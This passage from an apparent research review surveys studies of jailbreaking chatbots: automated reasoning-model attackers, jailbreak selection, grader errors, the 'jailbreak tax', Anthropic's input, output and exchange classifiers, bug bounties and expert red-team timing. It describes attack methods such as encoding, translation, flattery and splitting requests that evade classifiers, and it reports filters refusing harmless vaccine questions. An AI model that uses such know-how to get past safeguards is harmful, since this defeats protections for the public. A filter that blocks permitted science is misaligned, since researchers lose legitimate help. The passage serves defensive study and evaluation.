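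These results make it plausible that a jailbroken chatbot in 2024 could answer a dangerous question about biology correctly, provided that accuracy on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones and that the jailbreaks worked as well for biology as they did overall. The evidence also covers only single questions. When the institute asked for code to run laboratory robots, the models sometimes made up function names, and a long procedure offers many chances for mistakes like that. The attacks were also simple, and Cunningham's team found with Claude Opus 4 that more elaborate jailbreaks can make a model much less accurate.

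Researchers have since asked public chatbots directly about biological weapons. Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. The US Government Accountability Office also tested popular chatbots, and in May 2026 it obtained detailed plans from them for bombings and attacks on the power grid, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

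### Automated attackers

The attacks in 2023 and 2024 still needed people who knew how to build them. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models carry out the attacks instead: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. A preprint appeared in August 2025, so the systems date from that year. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with nine widely used models, which also included Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tried to get help with 70 harmful requests.

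The requests fell into seven categories: violence, cybercrime, other crimes, drugs, self-harm and suicide, poison, and weapons and explosives. There was no category for unrest or pathogens. The attackers relied mainly on flattery and on presenting the request as educational or hypothetical. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored each answer from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also targets, so they scored some of their own answers. However, on a sample of 100 answers, the average scores were close to the researchers' scores.

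The attackers obtained a top-scoring answer for 68 of the 70 requests, which is the study's headline rate of 97.14%. A request counts towards that figure if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded at any point in the conversation. The results for single targets are more informative:

| Target model | Requests with a top-scoring answer from at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |
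| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00% |

Under this attack, Claude 4 Sonnet gave top-scoring answers to two of the 70 requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 63. The models were all in use in the same year, so the gap suggests that developers had considerable control over how easily the attack worked. Plain requests rarely succeeded on any model. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, giving top-scoring answers to three of the 70.

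Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts, but in their tests the attacking models did not appear able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The researchers had to write detailed instructions with suggested tactics, which they have not published. Even then, Qwen3 235B mostly failed because it kept revealing its plans to the target or lost track of its role as the attacker. An unskilled person would therefore need a suitable model and instructions written by someone else, but many people could use the same good set of instructions.

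A simple defence worked well in a small trial. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if any earlier message had asked for something harmful. When DeepSeek-R1 was the attacker, using ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring answer. The researchers did not measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt.

The study gives less evidence about manipulation than its list of categories suggests. Cybercrime had the highest share of top-scoring answers, at 7.89%, and drugs the lowest, at 2.31%, so self-harm and suicide fell somewhere between the two. These shares are low because they count every reply, including the opening small talk. The researchers could check only some of the answers for accuracy by hand, and they do not rule out invented content. A score of 5 means that a model rated the guidance as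 something a layperson could follow, but the study did not test this with laypeople.

Many jailbreaks are public, but a newcomer can't know which will work on a given model. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that tried 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models, identified which worked best on each, and applied that knowledge to 1,239 new requests. The average success rate was 44% with no jailbreak and reached 73% with a strong single jailbreak. With five tries per request, the program's success rate was as high as 97%.

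Choosing the right jailbreak mattered most for the better-protected models. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the jailbreaks that did best on other models succeeded only 6% of the time, while the program reached 49% by finding less obvious ones. What it learned also carried over between subjects. When the program practised on requests from other fields, the success rates of its best practical version ranged from 82% for healthcare to 88% for finance, which supports the concern about universal jailbreaks. The experiment has no separate figure for pathogens, although some of its requests came from a benchmark on knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

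The 44% success rate without any jailbreak is far higher than the result for plain requests in Hagendorff's study, where the worst model gave a top-scoring answer to about 4%. The two figures measure different things, because Shukla and colleagues counted any answer that a grading model judged harmful, while a top score in Hagendorff's study required guidance that a layperson could follow. Shukla and colleagues also tested some very small models, and wrote or selected many requests in technical language that hides their purpose. Without a jailbreak, those requests succeeded 50% of the time and simpler ones 39%. A user may not need to know the jargon, because a chatbot can help rewrite a plain request in this way.

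It is harder to say what the 97% means for large-scale harm. A determined person can already strip the refusals from an open-weight model, so a better way of choosing jailbreaks adds little. The program would matter more if it worked on commercial chatbots, which have filters around the model. In a small trial on Grok, the program used what it had learned from a Llama model and succeeded 21% of the time, but results varied considerably with the settings and even the time of day.

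### Results by type of harm

None of these teams checked all of its harmful answers for correctness, and none had a person try to use them.

| Harm | What the researchers obtained | Models and year | Check on correctness or usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrest | General revolutionary rhetoric; xenophobic text; outline advice on disinformation (Shah and colleagues) | GPT-4, Claude 2, Vicuna-33B; 2023 | None; a model judged whether the text was harmful |
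| Unrest and terrorism | Polarising text; answers of varying detail on disinformation, recruitment, tactics and attack planning (terrorism researchers) | Two versions of ChatGPT, Bard, Nova, Perplexity; 2023 | Relevance only |
| Manipulation | Text encouraging despair; praise of cult-like devotion (Shah and colleagues) | GPT-4, Claude 2, Vicuna-33B; 2023 | None; nobody tested the effect on readers |
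| Manipulation | Answers to almost all of a public set of requests, reportedly including one for text urging suicide (AI Security Institute) | Four unnamed models; 2024 | None on the harmful answers |
| Manipulation | Answers to requests about self-harm and suicide, unpublished (Hagendorff and colleagues) | Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet; 2025 | Models judged whether a layperson could follow them; researchers checked some answers by hand |
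| Pathogens | Answers to private questions on dangerous capabilities, with no separate result for biology (AI Security Institute) | Four unnamed models; 2024 | Indirect, through harmless questions on similar subjects |
| Other technical harm | Instructions for making drugs and a bomb (Shah and colleagues) | GPT-4; 2023 | None reported |
| Other technical harm | Answers about poison, weapons and explosives, unpublished (Hagendorff and colleagues) | Nine models; 2025 | Models judged whether a layperson could follow them; researchers checked some answers by hand |
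| Mixed, with no separate result for the three harms | Harmful answers on finance, healthcare, education, cybersecurity, law and public harm (Shukla and colleagues) | 15 open-weight models, and Grok in a small trial; 2026 | None; a model judged whether the text was harmful |

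## What a jailbreak success rate measures

Two jailbreaks with the same success rate can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. One may get correct, detailed help with 40% of requests, while the other gets useless answers that count as successes only because the chatbot didn't refuse. The rate also depends on how many tries the researchers allowed for each request and on grading errors.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

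The role-play attack of Shah and colleagues makes a good worked example, because they published their grader's error rates. GPT-4 graded the answers and classed 42.48% of those from the GPT-4 target as harmful. To check it, the researchers labelled 300 answers themselves, 120 of them harmful and 180 harmless. Precision, the share of flagged answers that really were harmful, was 91%. The F1 score, which combines precision (P) with the share of harmful answers that the grader found, known as recall (R), was 76%. Since F1 = 2PR / (P + R), the recall follows from the other two:

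R = (F1 × P) / (2P − F1) = (0.76 × 0.91) / (1.82 − 0.76) ≈ 0.652.

So the grader found about 65% of the harmful answers. (An appendix gives the recall as 66%, and rounding explains the difference.) It flagged 42.48% of all the answers. If 91% of the flagged answers were harmful, the harmful answers it found made up 0.4248 × 0.91, or 38.7%, of the total. If it found only 65.2% of the harmful answers, the true rate was 0.387 / 0.652, or about 59%.

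That correction assumes that the grader made the same errors on GPT-4's role-play answers as on the 300 labelled ones, which is doubtful. The labelled answers came from both plain and role-play requests, and precision changes with how common harmful answers are. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that the grader flags, does not depend on that. It is about 8 in 180, or 4%, and using it in place of precision raises the estimate to 62%. But 4% is too high for plain requests, because it would have produced 37 false alarms among GPT-4's 860 plain answers, and the grader flagged only two. Most of the false alarms must therefore have come from role-play answers, where the rate was higher than 4%, which lowers the estimate again. Because recall was tested on only 120 harmful answers, the 59% could also easily be anywhere from 52% to 67% by chance.

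Ratings from a different group of people suggest correcting the result downward instead. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and compared their ratings with those of several automatic graders, including the one Shah's team had used. On a scale from 0 to 1, that grader's scores were on average 0.232 higher than the human ratings. This is probably because Shah's team was checking for a given kind of harmful content, such as xenophobia, whereas Souly's team wanted to know how useful an answer would be to an attacker. The 59% estimate may therefore be fair for how often jailbreaks produce harmful content, but much too high for how often they give practical help.

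### Answers that comply and say nothing

Souly and colleagues examined a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbreaks GPT-4 43% of the time. The published example stopped just as GPT-4 seemed to be starting on instructions for a bomb. When Souly's team repeated the attack and read the full answers, they found nothing anyone could act on. An attack like this can get a high success rate if the grader only checks whether the model refused.

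Their own test, StrongREJECT, uses 313 forbidden requests with checkable answers. A grading model first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5, and converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A vague but plausible answer rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness would score (0.25 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.5. An incoherent answer scores zero, the same as a refusal.

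These scores were on average 0.012 above the human ratings. Searching answers for refusal phrases, a method common in earlier papers, overstated success by 0.484 and tended to rank weaker jailbreaks above stronger ones. Most of the 37 jailbreaks that the team then ran against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B scored poorly, but an attacker who used the best one for each request would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99. The team deliberately chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so even a perfect score is not evidence of uplift.

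The choice of grader can turn a ranking of jailbreaks upside down. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests each, and graded the answers in three ways. Four of the attacks show the problem most clearly:

| Attack | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Qwen3 model using StrongREJECT's instructions |
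|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages such as Zulu | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Stories within stories | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under two of the methods and last under the third. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed simply translated the request back into English. The Qwen3 grader was not always the strictest, though, as the row for stories shows. It was also not a neutral judge of persuasion, because the same model had written the persuasive versions. Nobody systematically checked its verdicts against human labels, so its column is not a reliable standard for judging the other two.

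*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used human labels to compare six well-known graders on the same answers. The best grader, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one, agreed with people on 92.3% of one set of answers and 95.2% of another. The second set contained 330 answers without an outright refusal, and people judged 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks. A grader that gives a single overall verdict agreed with people on 85.5% of these 330 answers, but people confirmed only 64.7% of the successes it reported.

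Mu's figures imply that this grader counted about 85 successes, of which 55 were real, and missed another 18 real ones. The success rate based on its grades would have been 26%, close to the true 22%, even though about a third of the answers it counted as successes were failures. So a roughly correct overall rate does not guarantee that any particular "successful" answer is dangerous.

### One attempt and a hundred

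If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A developer can truthfully report that its model refuses 98% of attempts even though a user who tries 100 times will usually get an answer.

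Real attempts are rarely independent, however. A 2% average could also mean that one request in 50 always succeeds and the other 49 never do, in which case making 100 attempts at each request would still get only 2% of them answered. Most models fall between these extremes, because some requests are harder to get past a model than others. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, while one whose account the company closes after the fifth attempt will do worse.

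Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts by sending 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2. With one attempt each, none succeeded by any of the three grading methods. With 100 attempts each, at an ordinary setting for randomness, every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase. The classifier counted 80% of the requests as successes and the Qwen3 grader 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated the success rate at roughly 42%.

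Repeated attempts also magnify grading errors. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of useless answers, it has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 independent useless answers. Novices have the same problem when only one of 100 answers is good, because they cannot check scientific answers and may mistake a useless one for the good one.

The number of attempts allowed can decide which attack looks stronger. In tests on the model Vicuna, Nguyen's team first allowed the repeated rewriting attack up to 25 answers per request and the story attack only one. Rewriting had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the story attack. When both were allowed up to five answers, the story attack reached 66% and rewriting 16%. The rewriting attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so the number of answers does not explain the whole reversal. Rates from two papers with different limits on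 attempts are therefore not comparable, even if the models and requests are the same.

The success rate per conversation is the relevant measure for people in a mental health crisis who talk to a chatbot once, but the chance of success over weeks of trying is more relevant for someone determined to misuse a pathogen.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken answer can be specific, convincing and wrong. Researchers find this hard to measure, because few people are qualified to assess instructions for a weapon, and nobody should test them. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead used harmless questions with known answers. The researchers instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the answers anyway. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety tuning and reworded maths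 problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. To make sure the rewording did not itself make the problems too hard, they kept only those the model could solve when reworded about harmless subjects such as unicorns.

They define the tax as the share of the original accuracy that a model loses,

(*B* − *J*) / *B*,

where *B* is the accuracy of the original model and *J* is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it agrees to answer. Leaving out refusals keeps the quality of the answers separate from the attack's success rate.

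The tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. Under the worst attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, it lost 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% of problems solved. Telling the model to ignore the instruction to refuse did not lower its accuracy, so the loss came from the attack and not from the refusal training. Showing the model many examples of forbidden questions with answers lowered accuracy only slightly. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Across all the attacks, there was no clear relation between the success rate and the tax.

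Souly and colleagues had found a clearer pattern, in which the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to damage the answers most. They tested the jailbreaks on a model with its safety tuning removed, and on harmless exam questions for GPT-4o, so that willingness to answer no longer affected the results. The two studies also disagree about the rewriting attack, which was among the most effective in StrongREJECT and the most damaging in Nikolić's test. This is probably because a sum becomes unsolvable if the rewriting changes one number, while a request for general advice can be reworded a good deal and keep its meaning. StrongREJECT's grader also rates how convincing an answer is, so a wrong answer can still score well on that measure.

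Even a modest jailbreak tax matters in a long task. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right and a jailbreak works 99% of the time. With a tax of 2%, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 87%, and with a tax of 26% it is 66%. Although the jailbreak's success rate is the same in both cases, a procedure that needs ten correct answers in a row would succeed 26% of the time with the smaller tax and less than 2% of the time with the larger one, if errors were independent and the user could not spot them.

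### Whether the tax persists in stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high for the largest Llama 3.1 model as for the smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found instead that more capable models lost less. The Anthropic team tested 28 jailbreaks, mostly attacks that outside testers had developed against Anthropic's real safeguards, on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort.

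The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Nineteen of Zhu's 28 jailbreaks encoded the request, and weak models often failed because they could not decode it. Claude Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Greater ability does not help in the same way when an attack rewrites the request and drops part of the question.

Opus 4.6's accuracy on a set of very hard science questions fell from 92.4% to 87.3% under the average jailbreak, still well above the 74.2% that the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored without a jailbreak. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under the most effective attack against Anthropic's classifiers, which automatically searches for text to put in front of a request. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. The earlier result from Cunningham's team, in which Claude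 Opus 4 lost more than half its accuracy under one attack, is therefore a poor guide to newer models and other attacks.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance on some tasks. On questions about planning DNA cloning, jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's score from 97.0% to 73.2%. In a preliminary test of longer tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 that did not refuse requests searched the web and delegated work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by an average of 40%. Those tasks are closer to real work than single questions are, but the researchers had only roughly adapted the jailbreaks to them, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance.

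Some features of the main test favour the attacker. Zhu's team tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best result, which requires knowing the right answers. The questions were multiple choice, and in half of the ten versions the model received the options in plain text after it had done its reasoning. A novice asking an open question would have neither the right answers nor a list of options. The results show that strong models keep most of their knowledge under a jailbreak, but they are weaker evidence of how much of it an unskilled user could extract.

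### What remains in a delivered answer

Refusal rates have another weakness when a filter can edit an answer as well as block it. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, preprint, July 2026) argues that these rates do not show which safeguard acted or what information the user still received. An answer labelled "redacted" may still contain the useful part.

The first problem is that a final refusal rate doesn't show which safeguard refused the requests. One test used 47 pairs of biology requests, one harmless and one more sensitive, to evaluate two filters, each added to Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's own safeguards had already refused all 47 sensitive requests and 21 of the harmless ones. One filter changed nothing, and the other intervened on two more harmless requests. Someone who looked only at the final refusal rates could have concluded that the filters were good at distinguishing sensitive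 requests from harmless ones.

Mahato needed a reliable automatic checker to determine what edited answers still contained, and set standards for it in advance. The checker had to be right at least 90% of the time about the direction in which a deliberate edit had changed an answer. In 7,200 judgments, models from three families were right between 36.1% and 59.4% of the time when they scored several qualities at once. None qualified, so Mahato makes no claim about how much dangerous content the filters removed.

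The failure may be partly due to how Mahato asked the question. Agreement rose to between 79.0% and 93.1% when the checkers judged one quality at a time and chose from ranked categories, although the rules fixed beforehand did not allow that version to qualify. The edits were also artificial, and spotting an added or deleted passage is easier than knowing whether that passage would help someone in a laboratory. No people took part, so "uplift" in the title means a change in benchmark results. Mahato does not claim that any of the filters reduced biological risk.

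## Expert red teams and the added safeguards they test

Prompt experiments mostly reuse existing attacks. A red team devises new ones for a particular product while its filters are running, and can record how many hours that takes. That time matters because skilled attackers nearly always succeed eventually, and often the best a developer can hope for is to make it slow and difficult.

Some red-teamers are experts in the dangerous subject. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, was testing a chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025 when it told him how to plan a massacre, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Relman can judge whether such an answer is plausible, but one alarming conversation doesn't show how hard the safeguards are to bypass. The studies that measure this rely on skilled jailbreakers and usually have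 a model grade the answers.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it attacked. In two tests, it timed how long an expert took to find a single attack that would make a leading system comply with most requests about biological misuse. The two systems were released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Finding the attack took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute names neither system.

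On the earlier system, the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while the later system required a new jailbreak. Much of the 40-fold rise may therefore depend on whether a developer had fixed one published weakness. There is also only one result for each system, so a luckier or more skilled tester could have changed the ratio considerably.

The seven-hour figure is best read as the time an experienced attacker needs to find a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. Once someone has found a jailbreak, anyone they share it with can use it in minutes, until the company notices and fixes the weakness.

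In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a shorter account of the same result, the UK AI Security Institute cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Accuracy is the smaller concern here, since the institute's jailbreaks generally reduced it only slightly.

The seven-hour figure and Cisco's report of getting past major chatbots within five turns can both be true. A count of turns doesn't include the time spent devising the attack, and protection varies a great deal between products.

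### Why protection differs between companies and harms

The UK AI Security Institute found that some systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others released at about the same time took specialists many hours to break. It attributes the gap mainly to how much work each company had put into its defences and to which products the company chose to protect best. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Greater capability can also help an attacker, for example when the chatbot can process a language or code that a weaker model screening the conversation cannot.

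The strength of the safeguards also varied widely by type of harm. On the same model, the institute's experts took much longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Protection was uneven within subjects too, and systems answered some forbidden requests without a jailbreak.

One reason is that companies build some filters for a single subject, so a filter for biological weapons won't block a leaflet or a love letter. The institute adds that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to defend, because blocking it affects ordinary users little. Companies also have a stronger reason to start with weapons, since a single success could kill a great many people. The first paper on Anthropic's classifiers describes them as part of the company's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have singled out the danger of giving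 non-experts access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Persuasion has no distinctive subject matter for a filter to detect, as biology does. A filter can easily recognise self-harm, but cutting off a person who mentions suicide may leave them worse off than a careful reply would. Developers must therefore rely more on safety tuning for these harms, and skilled attackers get past safety tuning much more easily than filters. We can therefore infer little about unrest or manipulation from the 40-fold rise.

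### How input and output classifiers work

Anthropic's classifiers start from a set of rules in ordinary language, which the company calls a constitution. The version for chemical weapons permits listing common medications and explaining school chemistry, but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write requests and answers to match each rule. They made more examples by translating and rewording these, and by disguising them with known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks. Outside contractors supplied harmless examples, which help limit how often harmless requests are refused.

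Two language models are trained on this material to act as classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's message and blocks forbidden requests. It also blocks attempts to set up a code with the chatbot, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier.

The output classifier reads the chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it. After each token, it estimates how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful. If *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ are the tokens so far, the estimate is

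*s*ₖ = P(the complete answer is harmful | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ),

and the system cuts the answer off as soon as *s*ₖ rises above a chosen threshold. It has to judge early because it can't take back words the user has already read. A lower threshold stops more attacks and also more harmless answers, so every result for such a system depends on where the developer set it.

Sharma and colleagues tested what each layer contributed by running a random tenth of the prompts from a red-team exercise against different versions of the system. A model with no safety tuning gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety tuning lowered that only to about 14%. The input classifier brought it down to 2%, and the two classifiers together to 0.5%. Safety tuning did so little because the prompts came from skilled attackers who knew how to get round refusals.

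The starting rate of 16% is low for a model that refuses nothing. Many testers had changed the meaning of their requests to get past the classifiers, and the altered requests no longer produced the forbidden information. In the automated test on chemical weapons, the researchers first discarded any attempt that failed even on a model without refusals. The classifiers then cut successful attacks from 86% to under 5%. This filtering of attempts largely explains why a safety-tuned model without classifiers failed 14% of the time in one test and 86% in the other.

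### Thousands of hours of paid attacks

Sharma and colleagues ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws in a product, through the company HackerOne. They chose 405 people from 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. About 183 of them actively took part. Anthropic set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the guarded chatbot to answer them.

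A grading model compared each answer with a list of key points taken from an unrestricted model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unrestricted model's average score. The researchers gave testers help that a real novice would not get, telling them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, letting them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the paper's headline claim is "over 3,000". They calibrated the estimate with testers' own reports of their hours, so it may be too high. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all, or about $20 per estimated hour. An attacker with a serious purpose might well be more persistent, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger incentives could produce stronger attacks.

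None of the 113 submitted jailbreaks drew answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail the unrestricted model gave. Nine drew answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no jailbreak worked on more than five questions, and the best tester reached six by combining several. One submission appeared to succeed on all ten, but the researchers traced this to a programming fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They attributed the fault to the installation rather than the classifier, though a real attacker could have exploited it either way.

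Most of the best submissions also exploited the grading. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

They use a simple model to connect the results with real harm. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a procedure. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, for ten steps and about one in 27,000 for twenty. This is why a safeguard that often fails can still be valuable against long technical projects. But the steps in a real project are not equally hard to extract. In the bounty, four submissions succeeded on the most resistant question and more than 30 on the easiest. An attacker can also try again,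 look up a missing step elsewhere or make do with a partial answer.

The bounty's biggest weakness is that it tested a system no company could sell. Anthropic had tuned this prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. A more practical version followed, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computing needed to run the chatbot, but the bounty hunters never attacked it. The evidence of resistance to human attack and the evidence of few added refusals therefore come from different systems.

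### Judging the answer together with the question

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues tested a usable version of the older design and found two kinds of attack that beat it. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden request through harmless-looking material and has the chatbot reassemble it, so the input classifier does not detect the request. In the other, the chatbot answers in substitute terms, which look harmless when an output classifier checks the answer without the question.

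Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the message that prompted it. This costs about 50% more computing than the older design, so they added a cheaper classifier to screen all the traffic first. The full classifier then reads only what the cheaper one flags. If running the full classifier on everything costs 1, the cost of the two stages is

*a* + *f*,

where *a* is the cost of the first stage and *f* is the share of traffic it passes on. The first stage cost about a third as much as the full classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic, which gives 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43.

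The final system replaces the first stage with a probe. The probe reads an internal state that the computer has already calculated, so *a* is close to zero. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, which brings the total to 0.055, an eighth of the compute used by the earlier two-stage system. For these exchanges, the final score is a weighted average, 0.55 from the probe and 0.45 from the full classifier. The combination works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. A probe may also be harder to evade with a language or code that only the chatbot can interpret, since the probe does not rely on a weaker model to interpret the text.

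Red-teamers tried to get all four systems to answer eight target questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Rate per million attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
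| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In 2025, the older design added about 24% to the computing needed to run a chatbot. If that figure still holds, the final system would add less than 1%.

The robustness ranking is based on very few jailbreaks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, which is less than half the older rate and better evidence of an improvement. However, the target questions, the payments and the chatbots behind the classifiers changed during the testing.

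Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the older design to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, though they did find one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme have nonetheless beaten defences of this kind, using automated tools and substantial effort.

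A 30-hour attack would also be hard to hide. Testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour on the final system, which comes to roughly 3,400 attempts over 30 hours. Bounty hunters could continue after repeated blocks, but a company that monitors its accounts may close an ordinary user's account long before the 30 hours are up. Someone who had many accounts, or who bought a jailbreak from its finder, would avoid most of that risk.

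### The cost to legitimate users

The final system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, about one request in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design cannot account for most of the reduction. The earlier figure also came from a different set of rules and represents 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations.

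The refusal rate for the people most likely to meet the filter could be much higher than the average over all traffic. If one request in 1,000 concerned virology and every refusal fell on those requests, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the filter blocked half of all virology questions. The real concentration is unknown, but the studies suggest that refusals fall disproportionately on scientific requests. The 2025 classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and the probe tested in 2026 flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

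Vaccine research is an obvious place for such errors because it overlaps heavily with harmful work. Axios' *Hantavirus response stokes questions about CDC* (2026) reported in May 2026 that American health officials were evacuating 17 people from a cruise ship after a hantavirus outbreak. That month pell, a user of the discussion site Hacker News, wrote in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* about asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a vaccine against the virus. The filter paused the chat and displayed a message with an option to continue with the older Claude Sonnet 4 and a note that the filters occasionally pause safe conversations.

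This account shows a filter blocking a question whose stated purpose was to prevent disease. But it is one person's account of one general question, and it doesn't show that the filter delayed any public-health researcher working on the outbreak. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same problem from its writer's own experience and discusses whether a model could recognise good intentions. Offering an older model helps, since the user still gets an answer, but a scientist with a hard problem is likely to want the strongest model available.

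Companies handle dual-use biology questions differently. Claude Fable 5 rejects them all, according to Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. That makes it harder to hide a dangerous request among legitimate ones, but it also turns away scientists with legitimate questions. Anthropic also restricts suspicious accounts to older, less capable models, which leaves other users unaffected but works only if the company identifies the right accounts.

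OpenAI executives, worried about blocking health researchers, reportedly told staff that models should not refuse too often. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, which also reported that employees kept finding problematic answers from GPT-5 after its release. Both concerns were reasonable, but refusal rates alone are not enough to decide where to set the threshold for refusing. They count a blocked homework question and a blocked vaccine project equally, and they don't measure the harm that correct refusals prevent.

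### Safeguards for open-weight models

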